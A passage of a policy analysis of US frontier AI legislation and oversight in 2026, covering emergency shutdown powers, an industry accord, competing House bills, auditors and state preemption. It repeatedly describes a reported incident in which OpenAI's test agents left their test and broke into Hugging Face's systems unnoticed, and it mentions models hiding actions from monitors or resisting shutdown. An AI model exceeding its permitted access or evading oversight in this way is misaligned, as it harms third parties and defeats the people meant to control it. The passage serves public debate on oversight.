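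This is a good argument for an emergency power, but not for an unlimited one. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to show the company their evidence within two days. The suspension would expire after two weeks unless a judge reviewed the evidence in private and renewed it. None of these limits would have delayed the June 12 directive. The government therefore had more power than the problem required, which is one kind of overreach. The department has not published the evidence needed to judge whether the shutdown also did more harm than it prevented.

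### The standards the industry had written

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, also testified at the House subcommittee's June 4 hearing. The forum is an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), describes an agreement under which members share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The forum had also provided more than $10 million for research and published guidance on managing risks.

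In some of its more specific guidance, the forum suggests that an AI agent doing risky work should not have all three of these abilities: seeing private data, reading material from untrusted sources and sending messages outside. An attacker is more likely to steal the data through an agent that has all three. The forum also favors fixed limits on what an agent can reach, because nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. Companies would lose some convenience, since a restricted agent can do fewer jobs.

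The advice was sound, but the forum had no apparent way to make its members follow it. OpenAI was a member, and its agents broke into Hugging Face five weeks after the hearing. Meserole described no inspections, grades or penalties like those that gave the nuclear industry's INPO its influence.

Meserole followed the forum's policy against lobbying and did not ask for a particular law, but one of his points supports those who want government to prepare. He said that models' new hacking skills should not have surprised anyone, because progress had followed a long trend. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87% on a test of software engineering a year later. The leading models scored about 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. The forecast weakens the claim that lawmakers cannot plan because AI is wholly unpredictable, although it covered test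 scores rather than damage.

He also asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, so even voluntary cooperation needs some help from government.

In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Senator Maria Cantwell argued that federal scientists should lead the testing of frontier models. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told her the danger was too large for a voluntary system in which companies certify themselves, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. He pointed out that the national laboratories already employ biologists and nuclear weapons experts. Using them would address a gap in Trump's order, which covers only tests for hacking.

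### What the companies signed on September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named for the term that Trump, the same day, told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence." He signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments.

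The accord fits on one page. Hindustan Times summarizes it, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of checks.

| Layer | What the company promises | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How strong the controls must be |
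| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run or release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Get an independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, and whether the public sees the result |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | How quickly, and what happens if it doesn't |

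The promise about hacking improves on the 2023 commitments, which did not clearly cover accidents during testing. It applies during training and requires a result as well as a procedure. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, as they did with Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly claim that its controls had worked as promised. Sending reports to independent directors could also help, because OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board.

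The audit is less demanding because, as in Illinois, weak controls could pass if they worked as the company intended. The accord also does not require companies to publish a framework or an audit report, or to tell the government about an accident, all of which states had already required. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no penalties, and the signers wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time." The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that mislead customers, might still punish a company for breaking a public promise. It would be easy to prove that a company had promised an outside audit and never hired an auditor, but much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust," since the accord never defines the word.

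The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign it. A new company with a dangerous model would have made no commitments, although the Cato Institute thinks courts might eventually treat the accord as the normal standard of care. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this carries antitrust risk and notes that plaintiffs had already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

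The signers disagreed about how much the accord settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and he treated the matter as more or less finished.

### The administration's case for voluntary measures

The administration believes that America leads in AI because its companies are talented and the government has refused to burden them. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lists its aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping that lead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the accord, Vice President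 JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

One advantage of this approach is speed. Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary review, and companies signed the accord about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Senators had been discussing federal rules for frontier AI since 2023 without passing any. An agreement is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters when the tests become outdated within months.

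Companies may be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them for what it learns. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work, and developers know their models, so each can tell the other things that neither would put in a public filing. Meserole makes a related argument that building on channels people already trust is faster than creating new institutions. Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee, supported the review because the government "cannot be the last to understand" what the models can do.

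The Cato Institute likes the accord because outside auditors might find problems before anyone gets hurt, while companies remain free to choose their auditors and methods. The government does not license the auditors, so it cannot use them to control the industry. If something goes wrong, the audits can help a court distinguish negligence from an accident.

The history of nuclear power gives this approach some support, because INPO's peer pressure had a federal regulator behind it. After June 2026, AI companies knew that the government could shut down a model. One could therefore describe the administration's policy as self-regulation with a powerful regulator in reserve, the arrangement that worked best in earlier industries.

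The comparison fails in an important respect, however, because a threat makes companies more careful only if they know what behavior it is meant to discourage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had public rules and inspectors at the plants, so a utility knew roughly what would get its reactor shut down and could take precautions. Anthropic could not tell from the June 12 directive what precautions to take, because the government had not said what would have prevented it.

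Speed is also less of an advantage if companies agree quickly because they have promised little. Several signers already had safety teams and used outside evaluators. No one outside the government can judge how candid the companies have been, or whether the review has found a danger the companies missed.

### Hawley, Blumenthal and Painter on September 30

The day after the signing, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had proposed a licensing agency with Richard Blumenthal in 2023. He now stressed product liability, saying that the people who make a faulty product have to pay if "it causes people harm" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

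Liability would avoid much of what people fear from the Commerce Department's approach. Courts decide cases in public, under rules that apply to every company, and no official can demand a favor in return for allowing a model's release. The Hugging Face breach also suits liability fairly well, because Hugging Face could identify the culprit and OpenAI could afford to pay. But product liability mostly covers things a company sells, and the research model that did most of the damage was not for sale. A claim that OpenAI ran its test carelessly would probably fit better. Neither kind of lawsuit could fully compensate the victims of a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay.

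Chris Painter, the president of METR, made the less contentious request that developers and the government tell the public more about what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He said that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that they worked too fast and did too much for people to supervise in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems.

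The additional disclosure he proposes would give people a reason to trust companies' safeguards if they are good, and would give Congress evidence for stricter rules if agents keep escaping. Some details could help attackers, but a company can describe the cause of an accident without publishing instructions for repeating it.

Blumenthal dismissed the accord signed the day before, saying companies could choose to stop being "morally bound." The concern is realistic, since Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also said voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure, and urged Congress to move faster. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

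### A city council puts companies under oath

On October 5, the New York City Council questioned senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. RTTNews (2026) reports that the council had also subpoenaed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which did not attend. Musk had signed the accord for the company six days earlier. SpaceXAI's absence is a poor sign for those who hope the accord will make companies more open, although the accord did not require anyone to appear before a city council.

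Three former employees gave the warnings. Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind, said America might be "racing to build" its own adversary, and that AI with the wrong goals could eventually be a greater threat than China. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, said people could lose control of advanced AI if companies kept developing it as they were. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked for more transparency and slower development. Their experience inside the companies made their warnings worth hearing, but their most serious claims were forecasts and therefore uncertain.

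Council members pressed the companies on whether they could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. The question was fair, since the companies say they manage that risk, but making up a number would be worse than admitting that nobody knows. Council Speaker Julie Menin criticized the reliance on voluntary safeguards, and Google's Alice Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework. A city can do little to regulate a model that people use everywhere, so the hearing was useful mainly because four companies had to answer questions about safety under penalty of perjury.

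### What companies had done under the accord by December

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Ferguson's role matters because his agency is the most likely to punish a company for breaking its promises under the accord.

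Members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories on December 3, more than two months after the signing. The main public result was a schedule, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) attributes to a White House statement. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

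These dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas in October Meta had no deadline for doing so. But the White House did not announce that any company had completed any of the four layers. Anthropic could point to the METR team that had been working in its offices since October, but Amodei had promised outside evaluators before he signed the accord, so the team's presence does not show that the accord changed anything.

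The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may choose an auditor before either side knows what the audit must cover.

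## June to December 2026: the federal bills and the limits they set on government

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the frontier AI proposals before it. Two bipartisan House bills would let a federal department stop a dangerous model, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft law. The most detailed proposals would make the largest developers report accidents and accept outside checks, and would also define when officials may stop a model and who can overrule them. The limits on officials respond to the Commerce Department forcing two Anthropic models offline in June without explaining why, and the rules for developers respond to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed.

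### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier developers and, for three years, overridden state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among those who objected to the override. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, joined the other leaders of a Democratic AI commission in saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

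Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft among the committees that would have to approve it, and on July 23 they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would override state rules only on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. But the bill dropped the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress changed it.

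The narrower bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge decided to support it, according to Capitol Releases. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the override in the June draft a "generational mistake," ArcaMax reported. His group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) describes the July version as better but still unacceptable without major changes.

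### What the FRONTIER Act asks of companies

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as the states, 10²⁶ calculations, and adds duties as a company grows. Any developer above the threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. A developer that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether it followed the framework. One that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need a stricter assessment. This group would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

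The bill would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer choose all of its own standards. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would cover developers that have raised billions but sold little, though a developer with almost no sales would still escape most of the duties.

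Penalties under the FRONTIER Act would also accumulate, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from the discussion of SB 53, could earn $50 million by releasing a model a month before its filter was ready. California could fine it $1 million for that violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $30 million for the month, which is still less than the profit, but a court could also order Larkspur to comply.

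The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This would stop officials from extending the rules to small companies, but Congress itself would have to act if better methods let someone build a dangerous model with less computation. It is unclear whether states could regulate such a model, because the clause overriding their laws applies to every AI developer, while the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

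Unlike the audits in Illinois, the stricter assessment for the largest companies evaluates whether their safeguards are good enough. But the bill's standard is surprisingly permissive, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer in the first section could spend $20 million on a test and spare society an expected $55 million in harm. Without the test, the model would have a 2% chance of causing a $5.5 billion accident, an expected loss of $110 million. If the model's benefits were worth $1 billion, the developer's safeguards would meet the bill's standard without the test, even though the test was worth doing. A better standard would require developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

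### An order from an official or from a judge

The two House bills and Anthropic's draft give different people the power to stop a model. The details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) come from a draft dated July 13. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, ten days later. Anthropic's draft is private, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it. The size limits shown for Anthropic's draft come from a policy framework the company published in June.

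| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for larger companies | Companies that offer others a system costing over $100 million in computing, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
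| What companies must do | Report incidents within 72 hours and publish model reports; larger ones also need frameworks and audits | Keep the ability to shut a system down, and report incidents within 15 days | Test models, publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept outside evaluators |
| Who may stop a model | The secretary of commerce | The secretary of homeland security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
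| Harm officials must show | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in losses, or a loss of control without any injury | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Court review | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | As soon as the department issues an order | Before the model has to stop |
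| Expiry date | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; the act has no end date | None for orders or for the act | The length of a stop depends on the court's order |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leaves them in place | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could begin with a provisional order, and could skip the usual warning if the danger left no time for one. The order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the suspension, and any fix that would help. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to share the evidence and justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

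Anthropic had none of these assurances in June. Even under the bill, it might not have had a court hearing. A provisional order can last 45 days, and until the secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days. Under the bill, the department could do the same again without a judge deciding whether the shutdown was justified.

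The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it does not mention restrictions for other reasons, so the Commerce Department could presumably still use export controls if it feared something less than a catastrophe. An official with a weak case for restricting a model would then face fewer obstacles than one with a strong case. Anthropic's draft comes closer to solving this problem, since it would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model.

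Anthropic wants the Commerce Department to have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before a model must stop. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement after losing two products in an afternoon, but it would protect competitors too. A judge has nothing to gain from a developer's favors, and an official who needs a judge's approval has less to bargain with. The main objection is that AI agents can do a lot of damage while lawyers argue, although federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. A more lasting difficulty is that judges know little about AI and would hear much of the evidence in secret, so they might defer to the government.

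The Kill Switch Act would let a company challenge an order in a federal appeals court immediately, but it sets no expiry date for the order. The company could also ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider, though the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. Congress could combine the best limits from the two House bills. An official could still act first, as both bills allow, but the order would expire on a set date, as under the FRONTIER Act, and the company could go to court immediately, as under the Kill Switch Act.

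The required level of harm matters as much as the procedure. Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, resembles the definition of catastrophe in the state laws. Under it, officials could not shut down a model merely for giving offensive answers or embarrassing the government. Baker Botts notes that, judging by the incidents the leading companies had disclosed, AI had not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the threshold concerns risk, so the government could act before such harm occurred if it convinced a judge that the harm was foreseeable and near. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor the one in the FRONTIER Act specifies how probable the disaster must be, so two honest officials could disagree about the same test results.

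The Kill Switch Act relies more on events than on forecasts. Events are easier to prove but may come too late. The act partly makes up for this by counting some warning signs as incidents. If a model hides its actions from a monitor or resists being turned off, the department can act even if nobody has been hurt. The department must also match its response to the incident, so it might order a company to restrict only one group of users. The department would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which would help the law keep up with the technology but give officials far more discretion over who has to comply than the FRONTIER Act does.

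A shutdown order has little effect on an open model that people have already downloaded. The draft of the Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider how developers distribute their models, but would let the department decide what the developer of an open model has to do. California's SB 1047 had dealt with the problem by excluding copies outside the developer's control.

### Auditors whom the companies pay

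The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors who assess the largest developers. It calls them independent verification organizations, as California's SB 813 does. Each developer would choose its own licensed auditor. At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a more favorable version first. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

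A developer that picks its auditor can still look for a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. This would give auditors a good reason to put their warnings in writing. But the penalty only works if the government notices the failure, and the under secretary may hesitate to close one of the few firms able to do the work.

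The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. A practical argument for this is that few small firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could cost them billions. But Congress could have capped auditors' liability instead, which would have kept some of the incentive to be careful.

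The government could instead assign the auditors and bill the developers. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a fee to cover their registration, so Congress could use a similar fee to fund the audits. Developers would still pay, but they could not reward a friendly auditor with another year's work. But officials could assign a hostile auditor to a company they disliked. Assigning auditors at random from the licensed list would reduce both risks.

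An honest auditor may still have limited influence. The developer must say within 14 days what it will do about the recommended fixes, and the auditor must then say whether that is enough. The bill does not require the developer to make the fixes, though the under secretary could specify by regulation when it must.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." The FRONTIER Act also limits what states can require, though on fewer subjects. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate businesses that use AI, but they could not require a frontier developer to report more incidents than the federal government does.

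This ceiling is much easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, because the bill would replace the state rules with federal ones that are stricter in important ways. A developer would learn one set of definitions and report each incident once. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules, even if the federal administration did not.

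The objection is that states could not respond to later developments when federal officials did not. Three states passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none. Suppose that in 2029 researchers develop a reliable test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. California could not make developers publish the results, even if federal officials had no interest in the test. The under secretary would have to review the requirements for frameworks every year, so the federal rules could change, but nobody could force a reluctant under secretary to make them stricter.

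The bill could also cause SB 53's requirements to lapse months before anything replaced them, because it gives companies a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks but doesn't delay the override of state law. Congress could easily correct this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal counterpart takes effect.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. It would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do and override weaker ones. No bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Politico reported that the revision would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech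 Policy Roundup*, 2026).

A federal floor would let states respond to new dangers, but it would bring back some of the patchwork. It would also be hard to tell which state laws survive. A state law that requires reports within 24 hours but covers fewer kinds of incidents would be stricter than the federal standard in one respect and weaker in another. Courts would have to settle such questions one law at a time. Lieu accepts that Congress may override state laws once it has set a reasonable standard, but says he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

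Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Amodei has said that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, but the company's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects the three frontier laws mainly address.

The sponsors' June draft would have overridden too many state laws, though only for three years, while their July bill would permanently override a shorter list. Congress could compromise by combining the shorter list with the three-year limit. Companies would get a period of uniform rules, and before Congress renewed it, federal officials would have to show that they had used the time well.

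### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterward

Other proposals rely on the courts to deal with harm after it happens. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), two bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat), and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

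Lawsuits have an advantage over statutes that require specific precautions when nobody knows which precautions work. A statute written in 2026 might require a kind of monitoring that is useless by 2028. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to keep looking for precautions that work. Lawsuits also suit the bills' subject, hacking, because there is often an identifiable victim who can show a court what the damage cost.

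But a victim has to know whom to sue, and some of the organizations that OpenAI alerted to its agents' activity might never have found out on their own. Liability therefore works better with a duty to report. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, an outline rather than a bill, would require developers to report losses of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards and unsafe attempts by AI to improve itself. With these reports, victims could find the responsible company, and officials could see a pattern before a larger disaster.

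Fixed rules are most useful for duties that are easy to state and check, such as reporting an incident within three days. Liability is better suited to decisions about how much monitoring or security is enough. Congress can use both without giving one agency the power to decide every question.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want Congress to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down.

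The argument for a ban is that, unlike the narrower bills, it would not depend on auditors or others noticing a danger in time to respond. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and did not connect them. If agents become much faster and better at hiding, an emergency order may come after they have copied themselves elsewhere.

The definition is the main difficulty. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, and agents got into Hugging Face's systems without permission. If one of the listed abilities were enough, the ban would cover existing models, including those companies use to find and fix flaws in their own software. If a model needed all of them, a developer might not know the ban covered its model until it tried to turn the model off. The pause also has no fixed end. Senators proposed an AI agency in 2023, and Congress had not created one three years later.

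Other Democrats focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. According to press reports, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Trahan's revision would require disclosure and audits of the practice. Her approach is better suited to a danger that people cannot yet measure, because it would produce evidence about how close companies are to recursive self-improvement. However, a company could still continue the practice after disclosing the risk and passing the audit.

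### The Hugging Face breach under each proposal

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach if, as seems likely, the models exceeded the computing threshold. Its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exception for tests. The bill does not define the phrase, but agents that break into another company without being instructed to are a clear example.

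The report might even have come before the attack. The 72 hours begin when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced the misuse of an internal service to the test. If that counted as a loss of control, the company would have had until June 30 to tell the government, 11 days before its agents entered Hugging Face. A company that waited until July 21 would have been three weeks late and could have owed up to $21 million. OpenAI could have argued that a misbehaving test was still under its control on June 27, so it would help if Congress defined "loss of control."

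It is less certain that the government could have stopped the test. The secretary of commerce could restrict a model that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model that caused most of the damage. But the breach injured nobody and did little economic harm, so the secretary would have had to find that the agents might soon cause a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would face a similar problem and would also have to convince a judge. A judge would want a calculation, and Amodei's September warning of far more destructive attacks did not include one.

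The Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing." The research model may also fall outside the bill. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others, and OpenAI never offered that model. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did offer, also took part.

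The draft predates Hugging Face's announcement of the breach by three days, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so the exclusion was not a response to the breach. Lieu and Moran later cited the breach as an example of the risks their bill addresses. Some exception for tests makes sense, since developers should be free to provoke bad behavior without filing a report each time, but Congress could limit it to incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

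| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would OpenAI have had to report the breach? | Could government have intervened? | Would anyone have been liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Probably, within 72 hours | Only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk | Fines for breaking the act; no new right for Hugging Face to sue |
| Trahan's revision | Summary without bill text | Probably, since it would expand reporting | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
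| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Probably, if it counted as a major incident | Only if a judge found the risk large and near enough | Mainly under existing law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Probably not, because of the testing exclusion | Probably not, for the same reason | Fines for breaking the act; no new right for Hugging Face to sue |
| Cantwell's framework | Outline | Yes, as a loss of control over agents | Not through its reporting rule | Not through its reporting rule |
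| Hawley-Murphy and CLAIM acts | Proposed bills | Not their purpose | Not their purpose | Probably OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses | Not its main purpose | A pause on advanced development could have stopped the work beforehand | Not its main purpose |

No proposal clearly does all three things. The FRONTIER Act would give the government the earliest warning, and the liability bills would help Hugging Face most.

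### Whether existing law is enough

On December 2, a House Oversight subcommittee considered whether Congress needed new laws. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, noted that fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers are already illegal. He wanted to know where those laws fell short before Congress wrote more, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, suggested that private organizations might have to lead the effort to improve security.

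Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the most detailed case for relying on existing powers. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and he said it could use that authority to investigate how AI developers protect data. If existing law gave developers "too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms," he would consider "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks from frontier AI."

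That would be a duty of care, the approach California tried in SB 1047, and it would raise the same difficulty. No one has agreed on what reasonable mitigation requires, so Congress or a regulator would have to define much of the duty to make it clear. Otherwise a developer would learn the standard only when the commission or a court decided that the developer had failed to meet it.

Two other witnesses wanted Congress to do more. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory testing, incident reports and independent evaluations. He also wanted evaluators to have enough access to verify safeguards and track how fast development was moving inside the companies. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology focused on reporting. He said the government may learn of attacks on private companies only in a "soda straw way" until it implements an existing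 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

The Hugging Face breach helps to answer Burlison's question. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Hugging Face could probably sue for negligence without a new statute. But no law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach, and no federal law gave officials a power designed to stop a dangerous model. New law is therefore most needed for reporting and emergency powers, and most of the bills cover much more than that.

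### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choice. The poll is weak evidence of support for any particular safety bill, because it combined the two subjects and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers.

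The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then dies, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a package that might include it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the deadline.

They will have more influence when they do. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on November 18. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier safety bills, won a seat in the House. Trahan may go ahead with her revision even if Obernolte does not join her.

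Democrats still cannot pass a law alone if President Trump objects. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even ending a filibuster would take four Republican senators. In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, so a federal ceiling on state rules is the most obvious demand for Republicans to make in return for their votes.

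The elections also made a ceiling more valuable to the companies. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which could pass their own frontier AI laws in 2027. Each new law would give developers another reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for uniformity, but it would also give the states more to lose in the deal.
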